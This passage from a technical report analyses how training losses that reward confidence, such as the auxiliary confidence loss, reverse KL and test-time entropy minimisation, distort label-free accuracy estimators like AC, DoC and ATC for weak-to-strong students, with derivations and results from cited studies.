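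DoC = source accuracy − (1 − α) × (fall in weak-label support).

At α = 0.75, the loss divides every difference in confidence by four. As α approaches 1, the DoC estimate approaches the source accuracy. When seven target answers are right, DoC's error grows from 2.3 to 8.1 points.

ATC's estimate stays at 60% because the loss has kept the examples in the same order of confidence. The threshold moves from 0.66 to 0.915, and the same six target examples are above it. A developer who kept the threshold fitted before adding the loss would estimate 100% accuracy, because every confidence is now at least 0.875. Developers therefore have to refit the threshold for every student, and for every checkpoint while α is still rising.

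A flatter DoC can give better or worse estimates. In the earlier example with easy source examples and hard target examples, both students had a source accuracy of 95%. DoC estimated a target accuracy of 86% for the student whose true accuracy was 62%, and 62% for the student whose true accuracy was 86%. If the loss with α = 0.75 changed only their confidences, these estimates would rise to 92.8% and 86.8%. The estimate for the better student would become almost exact, while the error for the worse one would grow from 24 to 31 points, because DoC would now predict only a small change in accuracy for both.

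### Average confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy

Averaged over all inputs, the confidence formula gives, for hard labels,

AC = α + (1 − α)A,

where A is the student's agreement with its supervisor. With plain training α is 0, and AC equals agreement. With the loss, AC's error becomes

AC − s = α(1 − A) + (A − s),

where s is the student's accuracy. The loss adds the first term, which is never negative. The second term is the gap between agreement and accuracy that was there already.

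Suppose the student that is right 79% of the time and agrees with its supervisor on 84% of inputs keeps the same answers, and its confidence adjusts fully to each value of α. Its AC is then 84% at α = 0, 88% at 0.25, 92% at 0.5 and 96% at 0.75. AC would rise by 12 points during the warm-up while accuracy stayed at 79%. A developer comparing finished students by AC would have a reason to choose the largest α, regardless of its effect on their answers.

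After the warm-up, α is constant, so comparisons between later checkpoints are less distorted. But AC then barely moves. If the student improves only by no longer copying some mistakes, AC still falls when it should rise, by a quarter of a point for each point of accuracy gained, compared with a full point under plain training.

For soft labels, the derivation gives a range for AC. Under plain training, a calibrated supervisor that is right 70% of the time limits the student's AC to 70%. With α = 0.75, the limit rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 92.5%, and AC can't be below 75%. In the illustration of the largest gain, plain training gives an accuracy of about 74%, and AC is at least 4 points too low. The loss raises accuracy to 82%, but AC could then be anywhere from 7 points too low to 10.5 points too high, so the developer no longer knows whether AC is too low or too high.

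The added confidence can make AC more accurate if the student was underconfident. For the earlier student that was always right, the loss would raise AC from 70% to 92.5%. The estimate improves only because the student's true accuracy happens to be high, since the loss would give the same AC to any student with the same agreement.

### Examples on which the student overrules its supervisor

ATC still works after the change in scale, but the order of the confidences causes a separate problem. Under plain training, an ideal student always predicts the class that the weak labels favour in a group of similar inputs. With the auxiliary loss, it can overrule that majority, which is how it corrects systematic mistakes. The answers that do so have the least support from the weak labels, so they get lower confidence. At α = 0.75, the student's confidence is between 0.75 and 0.875 where it overrules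 the majority and between 0.875 and 1 where it agrees. ATC therefore ranks every answer that overrules the majority, including the corrections that the loss was meant to encourage, below every answer that agrees with it.

Suppose a student overrules its supervisor on 20% of source examples and 40% of target examples, and is right 90% of the time both when it overrules and when it agrees. Its accuracy is then 90% on both sets. ATC's threshold has to be set so that the lowest 10% of source examples fall below it, and these are half of the overrulings. On the target set, half of the overrulings make up 20% of examples, so ATC estimates 80% accuracy, 10 points too low. If the average weak-label support is 0.3 for overrulings and 0.9 for agreements, AC estimates 91.5% and DoC estimates 87%, both closer to the true accuracy than ATC's estimate.

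Now suppose the student is right on all the agreements but only half of the overrulings. Source accuracy is still 90% and the confidences are the same as before, so the estimates don't change. But true target accuracy is now 80%, which makes ATC exact, DoC 7 points too high and AC 11.5 points too high. Which estimate is best depends on how often the student is right when it overrules the supervisor, and we can't tell that from the confidences.

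A more practical difficulty is that rounding can tie many confidences at exactly 1. Many developers train models with 16-bit numbers. In the common bfloat16 format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so any confidence above about 0.998 rounds to 1. With α = 0.75, this happens to every example whose weak-label support is above roughly 0.992. If 95% of source examples are tied at 1 and source accuracy is 80%, no threshold has 80% of the examples above it, because any threshold below 1 has at least 95% above it and a threshold of 1 has none. Ranking examples by the difference between the two logits avoids the rounding if the software stores the logits precisely enough.

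### Entropy, squared-distance and product losses

Burns and colleagues also tried simpler ways to reward confidence. One added term was −(f − 0.5)², which gets lower as f moves away from 0.5. Another used entropy, which is highest at 0.5, but they print this term with the opposite sign, which would push predictions towards 0.5. Both terms helped in early experiments that trained only a linear classifier on the model's internal features. In full finetuning they generally did worse than the auxiliary loss, and they gave negative results when the classes were very unbalanced or without the batch balancing.

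A derivation suggests one possible reason for the difference. Suppose we add λ times the student's entropy to the usual cross-entropy on weak labels. The optimum then satisfies

f = q + λ f(1 − f) log(f / (1 − f)).

For q = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, this gives f = 0.81, so the student is more confident than its labels. For λ up to 1, the optimum is always on the same side of 0.5 as q, so the term raises AC but, unlike the auxiliary loss, does not allow the student to overrule the weak labels' majority. When λ is above 1, an answer against the majority can also be stable.

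In another variant, the target was proportional to the product of the supervisor's and the student's probabilities. With two classes, this multiplies the student's odds by the supervisor's odds. If both give a class 0.6, the target is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. If the student can match each target, its confidence in the class the supervisor favours keeps rising towards 1, because each match produces a higher target. This loss beat plain training on two language tasks but did poorly compared with the auxiliary loss. Replacing the product with a geometric mean gave no improvement. This may be because, if the student can match each target, the geometric mean's only stable point short of complete certainty is the supervisor's own probability, as in plain training.

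### Reverse KL and reverse cross-entropy

Training on soft labels normally minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q log(q / f), summed over the classes. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, instead minimise the reverse divergence, Σ f log(f / q). Forward KL heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to a class to which the supervisor gives some, whereas reverse KL penalises it for giving probability to classes to which the supervisor gives little. Reverse KL is meant to make the student concentrate on the supervisor's confident predictions and ignore the less reliable ones.

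With two classes, forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches the supervisor exactly, so they lead to different students only if the student can't match every label. Forward KL makes the student average the supervisor's probabilities over inputs it can't tell apart. Reverse KL makes it average the supervisor's logits, which follows from a result that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses for a wider class of divergences.

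Suppose the supervisor is calibrated and gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 on half of these inputs and 0.60 on the other half. The student predicts class 1 on all of them and is right 79.5% of the time. Its confidence is also 0.795 with forward KL, but it is 0.924 with reverse KL, which makes AC 13 points too high. A calibrated supervisor's accuracy is therefore no longer an upper limit on AC with reverse KL.

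Reverse cross-entropy, −Σ f log q, equals reverse KL plus the student's entropy, so minimising it directly rewards certainty. For two classes, the loss is linear in the student's probability f, so its minimum is at 0 or 1. A student that fully minimised the loss would put all its probability on one class for every input (unless the supervisor's logits average exactly zero). AC would then be 100% whatever the student's accuracy, DoC would equal the source accuracy, and ATC could not rank the inputs because they would all have the same confidence.

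Xu and colleagues tested a consequence of this by moving the soft labels closer to 0.5 without changing which class each label favoured. In the most extreme case, all the labels were between 0.4995 and 0.5005. Accuracy stayed high with reverse cross-entropy but dropped rapidly with ordinary cross-entropy. They also proved that, for two classes, a student that minimises reverse cross-entropy on these weakened labels also minimises it on the original ones. This robustness helps when a supervisor is unsure but usually right. It also means that the ideal student's confidence does not depend on how sure the supervisor was.

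Yao and colleagues tested reverse losses on GPT-2 students that learned to pick the more harmless or the more helpful of two replies. Reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of models and data, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12. Adding the auxiliary confidence term brought a further modest gain on the harmlessness data. They prove that a student trained with reverse KL beats its supervisor by at least the amount the two disagree. The proof assumes that the student can represent the truth exactly and that the set of functions it can learn is convex, as when only a final linear layer is trained. They warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases.

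### Does lower entropy help students generalise?

Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to want confident students. They measure error by cross-entropy against the truth and show that, on average,

student error ≤ supervisor error − reverse cross-entropy + student entropy + ε.

The reverse cross-entropy is between the student and its supervisor. The remainder ε grows as the student moves away from the truth and from a kind of average of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Because the student's entropy appears with a plus sign, the paper concludes that lower entropy favours students that outperform their supervisors, and it cites the auxiliary confidence loss as a way to lower that entropy.

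The conclusion depends on the other terms staying about the same, but sharpening changes them too. If a student raises its confidence from 0.70 to 0.95 on a group of inputs without changing its answers, its cross-entropy against the truth improves only if it is right on more than 85% of them. Below that, the added penalty on wrong answers outweighs the benefit on correct ones. Lower entropy can still improve accuracy by keeping the student from copying mistakes in the weak labels, but this effect is separate from becoming more certain of the same answers.

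Xu and colleagues compared five losses on 12 combinations of supervisor, student and dataset, using GPT-2 and Qwen models. Symmetric cross-entropy is a weighted sum of ordinary and reverse cross-entropy. Confidence-adaptive cross-entropy, which they propose, uses reverse cross-entropy when the supervisor's confidence in a label is below a cutoff and ordinary cross-entropy otherwise. The averages and counts below are calculated from their results.

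| Loss | Mean accuracy, harmlessness | Mean accuracy, helpfulness | Better than cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.2% | 67.4% | – |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 94.9% | 68.0% | 7 of 12 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 95.2% | 68.0% | 7 of 12 |
| Confidence-adaptive cross-entropy | 95.5% | 68.4% | 12 of 12 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 95.3% | 68.7% | 10 of 12 |

The auxiliary loss adds only 0.6 points on helpfulness and nothing on harmlessness, far less than the best results of 2023. This fits what Burns and colleagues found for narrow gaps in size between supervisor and student, since the models here are much closer in size than their smallest supervisor and largest student. Reverse cross-entropy rewards certainty more than any other loss in the table, yet students trained with it are the least accurate on harmlessness, so greater confidence does not reliably mean greater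 accuracy.

Confidence-adaptive cross-entropy has the best record against ordinary cross-entropy, but it could be the worst for the accuracy estimates. It applies reverse cross-entropy to inputs where the supervisor was unsure, which in the ideal case drives the student's confidence to 1. It applies ordinary cross-entropy to the other inputs, which keeps the student's confidence near the supervisor's, perhaps 0.95. If the student can tell the two kinds of input apart, it ends up most confident where the supervisor was least confident.

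Suppose the supervisor is unsure on 30% of source examples and 60% of target examples. If the student is right on 70% of the unsure examples and 95% of the others, its accuracy falls from 87.5% on the source set to 80% on the target set. With the confidences just described, AC gives 98% and DoC 89%. ATC's threshold lies among the examples on which the supervisor was sure, and since the target set has fewer of them, ATC rises to about 93%. The DoC and ATC estimates are both higher than the source accuracy, although the student's accuracy fell by 7.5 points. A real network trained briefly would not reach this extreme, but a developer using such a loss should check whether the student's confidence still rises with the supervisor's.

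*Trust Functions* gets more out of weak labels by filtering them, without an auxiliary confidence term. When a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model supervised a 13-billion-parameter one on multiple-choice questions, training on random weak labels gave an average accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 80.9% for filtered labels and 81.2% for correct ones. Filtered labels did about as well as correct ones for five of the eight pairs of models tested, and significantly better for one. Cleaner labels should also bring agreement closer to accuracy, which would help AC. But the filter tends to keep easier examples, so the student's confidence may still be wrong on the harder ones it never trained on.

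## What experiments show when training rewards confidence

No published study appears to have applied AC, DoC or ATC to weak-to-strong students, so the derivations for the auxiliary confidence loss have not been tested directly. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers that adapt to new, unlabelled images by becoming more confident in their own answers. Researchers have measured both the accuracy of these classifiers and the error in confidence-based estimates of it. There is less evidence for language models.

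### Entropy minimisation at test time

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to new data as it processes that data, without labels. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) does this by lowering the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. ATC can use the same measure, with its sign reversed, to rank examples.

Many networks standardise their internal signals with means and standard deviations stored during training. For each new batch of images, Tent replaces these with values computed from the batch, then takes one gradient step to lower the entropy of the network's predictions on it. This step changes only the scales and offsets applied after standardisation, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

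The easiest way to lower entropy on a single image is to put all the probability on the class the model already ranks highest. But all the images share the adjustable parameters, so training can't do this for each image separately, and it changes some of the model's predictions.

On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error rate was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with new standardisation values alone and 14.3% with Tent. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%. Most of the improvement came from the new standardisation values, and rewarding confidence lowered the error rate by a further 3 to 5 points. Rewarding confidence can also increase errors. When Wang and colleagues adapted a classifier of handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

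Tent, like the auxiliary confidence loss, rewards a model for being sure of its current answers. However, its starting model learned from correct labels, so there are no supervisor's mistakes to copy. No labels constrain the model during adaptation either, whereas the auxiliary loss keeps at least a quarter of its weight on the weak labels. The two losses also pull hardest on different examples. For two classes, a short calculation shows that the gradient of Tent's entropy loss with respect to the logits is zero at a confidence of 0.5 and largest at about 0.82. The self-training part of the auxiliary loss pulls hardest on answers just above 0.5.

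### Accuracy rises, then falls

Wang and colleagues mostly adapted their models for a single pass over the data. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) ran Tent for up to 50,000 steps on corrupted ImageNet images and found that accuracy rose and then fell. Accuracy peaked at different times for different datasets.

They explain this through the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes for each image just before the final classification. At first, the embeddings form tighter clusters near the average embeddings of the training classes, and accuracy improves. Later, the clusters drift away from those averages and accuracy declines.

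The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling, so tightness can't show whether a model is improving. The same is probably true of AC, since the training objective pushes confidence up in both phases. The drift of the clusters was more informative. Its correlation with the change in accuracy was −0.79 in the second phase, but measuring drift requires the training data.

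Press and colleagues also tested the idea that entropy minimisation works by strengthening answers that are already right. They removed every image that the network initially classified correctly, 45% of the total, and adapted the network to the rest. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when they removed nothing. When they removed every image whose correct class was among the network's top ten guesses, accuracy still rose by 7.88 points.

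This result limits how literally we can take the earlier derivation in which a student's first leaning decides its final answer. The derivation treats each group of similar inputs separately. In a real network, training on one group also changes the answers on others, so reinforcing wrong answers in one group can still improve accuracy in another.

### Estimating accuracy from changed predictions

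Press and colleagues used these findings to build an estimator called Weighted Flips. They reasoned that if a network already separates the classes well, entropy minimisation will change few of its predictions. The estimator works as follows:

1. Classify 1,000 target images and record each predicted class and its confidence.
2. Adapt the network for 1,000 steps with RDumb, a form of entropy minimisation that skips uncertain images and images whose outputs resemble earlier ones.
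3. Classify the same 1,000 images again and find those whose predicted class has changed.
4. Add up the initial confidence percentiles of the changed images, so that a change counts for more if the network was surer at first.
5. Convert the total into an accuracy with a curve fitted to datasets that have correct labels.

For a ResNet-50 network, the fitted curve is

accuracy (%) = 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66,

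where x is the total, with percentiles written as fractions. If 200 predictions change and their average percentile is 0.5, x is 100 and the estimated accuracy is about 47%. If no predictions change, the estimate is 75.66%. Press and colleagues also applied this curve to other networks without refitting it, and for five of them the average error was smaller than for ResNet-50. Refitting can still help: for a vision transformer, a different type of network, it reduced the average error from 6.61 to 4.15 points.

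Press and colleagues compared this estimator with AC, DoC and ATC on 23 groups of images. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points for some of them.

| Target images | AC | DoC | ATC | Weighted Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, corrupted photographs | 10.06 | 6.61 | 7.44 | 4.79 |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs | 5.58 | 2.41 | 0.45 | 4.70 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 23.21 | 19.65 | 0.37 | 1.88 |
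| ImageNet-A, hard photographs | 45.12 | 41.57 | 20.51 | 21.61 |
| Deliberately obfuscated images | 99.90 | 96.34 | 99.90 | 4.58 |
| Average of all 23 | 26.02 | 22.29 | 11.81 | 5.75 |

On the obfuscated images, the network was almost fully confident and almost always wrong. That dataset accounts for much of ATC's disadvantage. Without each method's worst dataset, the average error is 7.81 points for ATC and 5.03 for Weighted Flips. ATC was more accurate than Weighted Flips on 10 of the 23 datasets. DoC improves on AC by about 3.6 points on most datasets, which suggests that the network was only slightly overconfident on its source data and far more overconfident on the shifted images.

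These are errors in estimating the network's accuracy before adaptation, because Weighted Flips uses entropy minimisation to probe the model whose accuracy it estimates. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well AC, DoC and ATC perform on a model that training has already made more confident.

Weighted Flips may also be hard to use on weak-to-strong students. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, at most about five predictions changed per dataset, and the error was 16.64 points even with a new curve. The language tasks of Burns and colleagues have only two classes. A student trained with the auxiliary loss may also give answers that further sharpening won't change. Few predictions would then change, and the estimate would be high regardless of accuracy.

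### Confidence estimates after adaptation

In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested the estimators on adapted models, but they focused on an alternative called ALine. On some shifted datasets, plotting many networks' target accuracy against their source accuracy gives a straight line after a suitable rescaling. The rate at which pairs of networks agree follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so ALine fits the line to agreement rates and uses it to convert a network's source accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy.

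The pattern was weak for several kinds of shift until Kim and colleagues adapted the networks. With Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images, for example, the line explained less than 40% of the variation in target accuracy or agreement before adaptation and nearly all of it after adaptation with Tent.

One of the adaptation methods they tested updates only the standardisation values, so comparing it with Tent gives a rough measure of what rewarding confidence adds. The table shows accuracy, then mean absolute errors in percentage points. DoC-feat is the version of DoC that Kim and colleagues used.

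| Images | Adaptation | Accuracy | AC | DoC-feat | ATC | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | None | 68.62% | 17.42 | 15.03 | 8.31 | 5.87 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Standardisation only | 83.13% | 7.53 | 4.79 | 3.69 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Tent | 84.57% | 7.66 | 4.65 | 4.25 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100-C | None | 40.96% | 18.34 | 12.82 | 5.05 | 7.22 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Standardisation only | 57.31% | 11.81 | 4.42 | 2.89 | 1.13 |
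| CIFAR-100-C | Tent | 58.89% | 14.85 | 5.59 | 6.60 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-C | None | 19.59% | 17.34 | 13.72 | 3.95 | 5.95 |
| ImageNet-C | Standardisation only | 30.95% | 2.86 | 2.63 | 7.37 | 6.09 |
| ImageNet-C | Tent | 43.42% | 12.70 | 6.54 | 5.98 | 4.57 |

Compared with no adaptation, Tent made AC and DoC-feat more accurate on all three datasets, but this improvement came from the standardisation. Adding the entropy step, which rewards confidence, made AC less accurate on all three, slightly on CIFAR-10-C and by almost 10 points on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C, the step raised the networks' accuracy by 12 points, so if they were overconfident both with and without it, it also raised their mean confidence by about 22 points.

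DoC-feat lost less than AC, as the derivation for the auxiliary loss predicts. ATC's error rose on both CIFAR datasets and fell on ImageNet-C. A uniform sharpening that kept the examples in the same order would have left ATC unchanged, so entropy minimisation must have done more than rescale the confidences.

ETA, another form of entropy minimisation, skips the images on which the network is least certain. On ImageNet-C, its accuracy was 43.44%, almost the same as Tent's, but AC's error was 34.38 points, compared with 12.70 for Tent. ATC was off by 10.21 points and DoC-feat by 7.91. This is the clearest measured case of two training methods giving nearly the same accuracy but very different values of AC.

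Kim and colleagues also compared ways to choose Tent's settings without target labels. An existing criterion based on the entropy of the model's predictions worked well on CIFAR-10-C, where the models it chose were on average 2.65 points less accurate than the best available. On the two-class tissue images from a new hospital, the average gap was 32.29 points, and it was 48.37 points when the choice was between learning rates. Choosing by accuracy on labelled source data gave an average gap of only 0.62 points.

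The tissue result is a warning against comparing students by AC, since low entropy and high confidence go together when there are two classes. But it is a harsher test than most weak-to-strong training would be. Some learning rates presumably made the classifier collapse, and in weak-to-strong training the weak labels in the auxiliary loss would make that less likely.

ALine had the smallest error in most of these comparisons, but it needs correct source labels and a set of networks. Kim and colleagues tested networks trained on correct labels, not students that share a supervisor and might agree with each other by repeating its mistakes.

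### When adaptation fails

In *AETTA*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at cases where adaptation makes a model worse. When they ran Tent on a changing series of CIFAR-100 corruptions, accuracy fell batch by batch while confidence rose, and the predictions concentrated on a few classes.

The estimator uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. It classifies each batch once with the complete network and ten times with dropout, then counts how often the answers differ. This disagreement rate equals the expected error rate if the dropout versions behave like independently trained networks and their votes are calibrated, meaning that a class chosen by 70% of them is correct 70% of the time.

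Overconfident models break the second condition, so AETTA multiplies the disagreement rate by a correction factor:

estimated error = disagreement × (E / Emax)⁻³

Here E is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and Emax is its highest possible value. If the average prediction is spread evenly across the classes, the factor is 1. If E is 80% of its maximum, the factor is 1.95, so a disagreement rate of 10% becomes an estimated error rate of 19.5%.

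Lee and colleagues tested AC with temperature scaling but did not test DoC or ATC. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points for models adapted with Tent, either to one type of corruption at a time or to 15 types in a row.

| Images | AC, one corruption | AC, 15 in a row | AETTA, one corruption | AETTA, 15 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 6.26 | 41.10 | 4.00 | 9.05 |
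| CIFAR-100-C | 17.34 | 58.29 | 6.89 | 5.85 |
| ImageNet-C | 20.67 | 19.34 | 6.14 | 5.66 |

On both CIFAR datasets, AC was far less accurate after the longer series, and Lee and colleagues found that it overestimated accuracy as the models deteriorated. AC's error on ImageNet-C hardly changed. Other adaptation methods were more stable. With SAR, which filters out unreliable images and is designed to prevent such collapses, AC's error on CIFAR-10-C was 5.21 points in both settings.

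Part of every error here is noise, because Lee and colleagues estimated accuracy separately for each batch of 64 images. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its accuracy still varies from batch to batch, so an estimator that always returned 80% would be off by about 4 points on average. AETTA's smallest errors are close to that.

Lee and colleagues used AETTA's accuracy estimates to decide when to reset a model to its original state. They reset it when five successive estimates were lower than the previous five, or when the estimated accuracy fell below a set minimum. This raised accuracy by an average of 11.73 points across six adaptation methods, compared with 8.74 points for resetting whenever the type of corruption changed, which requires knowing when that happens.

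But nearly all of the gain came from Tent and EATA, two methods that had failed badly. Accuracy fell by about 5 to 6 points for three of the other four methods. An estimate that can detect a 30-point collapse may still trigger harmful false alarms, and it would be too coarse to find the best student checkpoint among those that differ by 1.5 points.

Comparing a model with its previous version, without dropout, takes less compute. When Lee and colleagues tried this, successive versions agreed almost all the time, so average errors ranged from 18.5 to 67 points across the six combinations of dataset and setting. High agreement between neighbouring student checkpoints would also be poor evidence that either is accurate.

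AETTA's correction might also miss the typical failure of a weak-to-strong student. Suppose a two-class student confidently copies its supervisor's mistakes in a recognisable region, but still splits its answers evenly between the classes, as the batch balancing in the auxiliary loss encourages. Its average prediction is then close to 50–50, so the correction factor is close to 1. If dropout rarely changes the confident answers, the disagreement rate will be low and AETTA will overestimate accuracy.

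### Students retrained on their own answers

In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) studied actual weak-to-strong students. They used language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on eight datasets, covering skills such as mathematics, planning and answering science questions. Each student learned from the labels of the next smaller model.

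They then tested whether the student could keep improving on its own. They used the trained student to relabel the data, then trained a second version of the strong model on the new labels. This version answered fewer questions correctly than the first. Mixing the student's labels with the weak labels gave better results than the student's labels alone, but no better than the weak labels alone.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the student's overconfidence and to a lack of variety in the data it labels. As indirect evidence of overconfidence, they point to questions that the weak model answered correctly and the student got wrong, and suggest that the student was too confident to learn from those labels. Counts of right and wrong answers can't establish this, because the student might also miss those questions for lack of training or because they are hard for it to learn.

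The derivation for hard labels gives a clearer reason to expect high confidence in the second version. The first student now supervises it, so if it fits the labels as well as possible, its AC equals its agreement with the first student. The two models have the same size and pretraining, so their agreement, and therefore AC, could be close to 100% even as accuracy declines.

This procedure is more extreme than the auxiliary confidence loss because the second version is no longer trained on the weak labels. It corresponds roughly to an α of 1, with the student's answers frozen after the first round. The partial recovery with mixed labels suggests that the weak labels are still useful, which may be one reason the auxiliary loss can help where plain self-training does harm.

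### Language models trained to predict their own accuracy

A developer can train a model to report how likely it is to be right instead of rewarding it for certainty. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, using ten open-weight language models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained a small set of additional weights and a linear readout that predicts the model's accuracy before it answers. They used correct labels, which gave these models much better information than a weakly supervised student would have.

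Yax and colleagues define accuracy on a question as the probability the model gives to the correct option. They also measure consistency, which ignores correctness and looks only at how concentrated the probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

If a model gives one wrong option a probability of 97% and the other three options 1% each, its accuracy on that question is 1% but its consistency is 0.88.

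Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, the average correlation was 0.73. Part of this difference may come from the change in how confidence was measured, since the untrained models stated a number in words and the trained ones used the readout.

How closely the trained confidence followed accuracy or consistency depended on how familiar the questions were. On new kinds of arithmetic close to the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics absent from its training questions, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model was much too confident on many questions for which it reliably chose the same wrong answer.

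The other models mostly showed the same pattern. In those trained on arithmetic, confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence was closer to consistency on questions farther from the nearest training questions. The link with consistency appeared early in training and carried over to other subjects, while the link with accuracy developed later and held only near the training questions.

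With two options, consistency rises and falls with ordinary confidence. A trained readout may therefore have the same weakness as AC on unfamiliar questions and assign high confidence to mistakes the student learned from its supervisor. Training the readout on trusted labels for easy questions might not prevent this.

Yax and colleagues did not test weakly supervised students, and their models answered without written reasoning. They also compressed the models to 4-bit numbers to fit them on one graphics processor. Larger models that reason before answering might detect their own errors better on unfamiliar questions.

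## Ways to correct the estimates

The supervisor's labels are enough to correct the part of AC's error that comes from the student's overconfidence about agreeing with its supervisor. Correcting the rest, which comes from the gap between agreement and accuracy, requires correct labels, another model or an assumption about the supervisor's mistakes. No published study appears to have tested these corrections on weak-to-strong students, so the measurements below come from other classifiers, and the claims about students are derived rather than measured.

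### Temperature scaling on weak labels

If a developer fits the temperature on the supervisor's labels, temperature scaling brings AC close to the rate at which the student agrees with the supervisor. Suppose a student agrees with its supervisor on 84% of inputs, is right on 79% and has an AC of 96%. Scaling lowers AC to about 84%, still 5 points above the student's accuracy. The developer gains little, because fitting the temperature already required measuring agreement.

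Scaling on weak labels can also make AC worse. For the earlier student that was always right, the auxiliary confidence loss raised AC to 92.5%. Scaling on hard weak labels would bring AC back to 70%, the student's rate of agreement with its supervisor, increasing its error from 7.5 to 30 points.

A developer who used the auxiliary loss knows α and can try to undo the loss directly. In the ideal case, confidence equals α + (1 − α)c, where c is the weak labels' support for the student's answer, so

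c = (confidence − α) / (1 − α).

In the example with ten predictions, this correction lowers the mean target confidence from 0.937 back to 0.748 and restores the AC and DoC estimates of plain training. Temperature scaling can't reproduce this exactly, because with two classes it never brings confidence below 0.5, while c is below 0.5 whenever the student's prediction differs from the majority of the weak labels.

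The formula is fragile because it assumes that the student has fully fitted the loss. With α = 0.75, it multiplies any departure from the ideal confidence by four, so a mean confidence that is 2 points too high gives an estimate that is 8 points too high. Even when the formula works, it recovers only the weak labels' support for the student's answers, which still differs from accuracy.

### Temperature scaling on trusted labels

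Trusted labels move AC towards accuracy on the distribution they come from. The usual fitting method minimises the average of −log p, where p is the scaled probability of the correct class. With two classes, setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ m × (correct − confidence) = 0,

where m is the logit of the predicted class minus that of the other class, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The fit therefore gives more weight to the predictions with the largest logit differences. Mean confidence can still differ somewhat from accuracy, even on the examples used for fitting. Choosing the temperature that makes the two averages equal, as Li and colleagues do, avoids this.

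Neither method changes which of the student's answers have the highest confidence. The earlier student confidently copies all its supervisor's mistakes in a region holding 30% of inputs. A high temperature can lower all its confidences to about 0.7, which makes AC correct. If the region then grows to 60% of inputs, accuracy falls to 40% but AC stays at 70%. With two classes, temperature scaling leaves ATC's estimate unchanged.

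Trusted labels for easy examples can fail to correct the estimate for hard ones. In the earlier easy-to-hard example, both students had 95% accuracy and 95% mean confidence on the easy examples. The temperature that matches mean confidence to accuracy there is 1, which leaves confidence unchanged, so AC on the hard examples would stay 24 points too high for one student and 24 points too low for the other.

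Developers may have to refit any correction based on trusted labels when the data changes. Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 episodes in which a new kind of harmful content entered a safety classifier's traffic. When they used a limited budget of new labels to update their estimates of the classifier's correctness, performance returned to its earlier standard, within set tolerances, in 79 episodes.

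### Correcting for a known supervisor accuracy

If a developer knows the supervisor's accuracy a, agreement can give an estimate of the student's accuracy without labels for the target examples. In a two-class task, the models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent given the true class, and each model errs equally often on both classes, then

A = sa + (1 − s)(1 − a),

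which rearranges to

s = (A − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1).

With a supervisor accuracy of 70% and agreement of 66%, the student's estimated accuracy is 0.36 / 0.4 = 90%. This estimate is sensitive to errors in the value used for supervisor accuracy. With the same agreement, a supervisor accuracy of 68% would give 94%, and 72% would give 86%.

Independence means that the student is wrong on the supervisor's mistakes no more often than elsewhere, so the copied-error rate r equals the student's overall error rate, 1 − s. Weak-to-strong training tends to break this condition because it teaches the student the supervisor's mistakes. Combining the formula with the bias identity gives the resulting error:

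estimate − s = 2(1 − a)(r − (1 − s)) / (2a − 1).

If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the estimate rises by 15 points for every 10 points by which r exceeds the student's error rate.

The formula clearly fails when agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, a, because the estimated accuracy is then above 100%. For example, if a is 70% and the student copies its supervisor on every input, agreement is 100% and the estimate is 175%. Burns and colleagues often found agreement above a under plain training. If agreement is 70%, the estimate is 100%, which is possible, but the true accuracy is just 70% when the student copies half of the supervisor's mistakes. The auxiliary confidence loss lowers agreement, so it may turn an impossible estimate into a plausible one that is still wrong.

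Error rates that differ between classes can also produce a plausible but wrong estimate. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and both models are right on 90% of class 1 and 50% of class 0, with independent errors within each class. Each model is 70% accurate, and they agree on 82% of class 1 and 50% of class 0, or 66% overall. The formula again gives 90%, which is 20 points too high. The derivation works if either model has the same error rate on both classes, so a developer could check the supervisor's rates on trusted labels.

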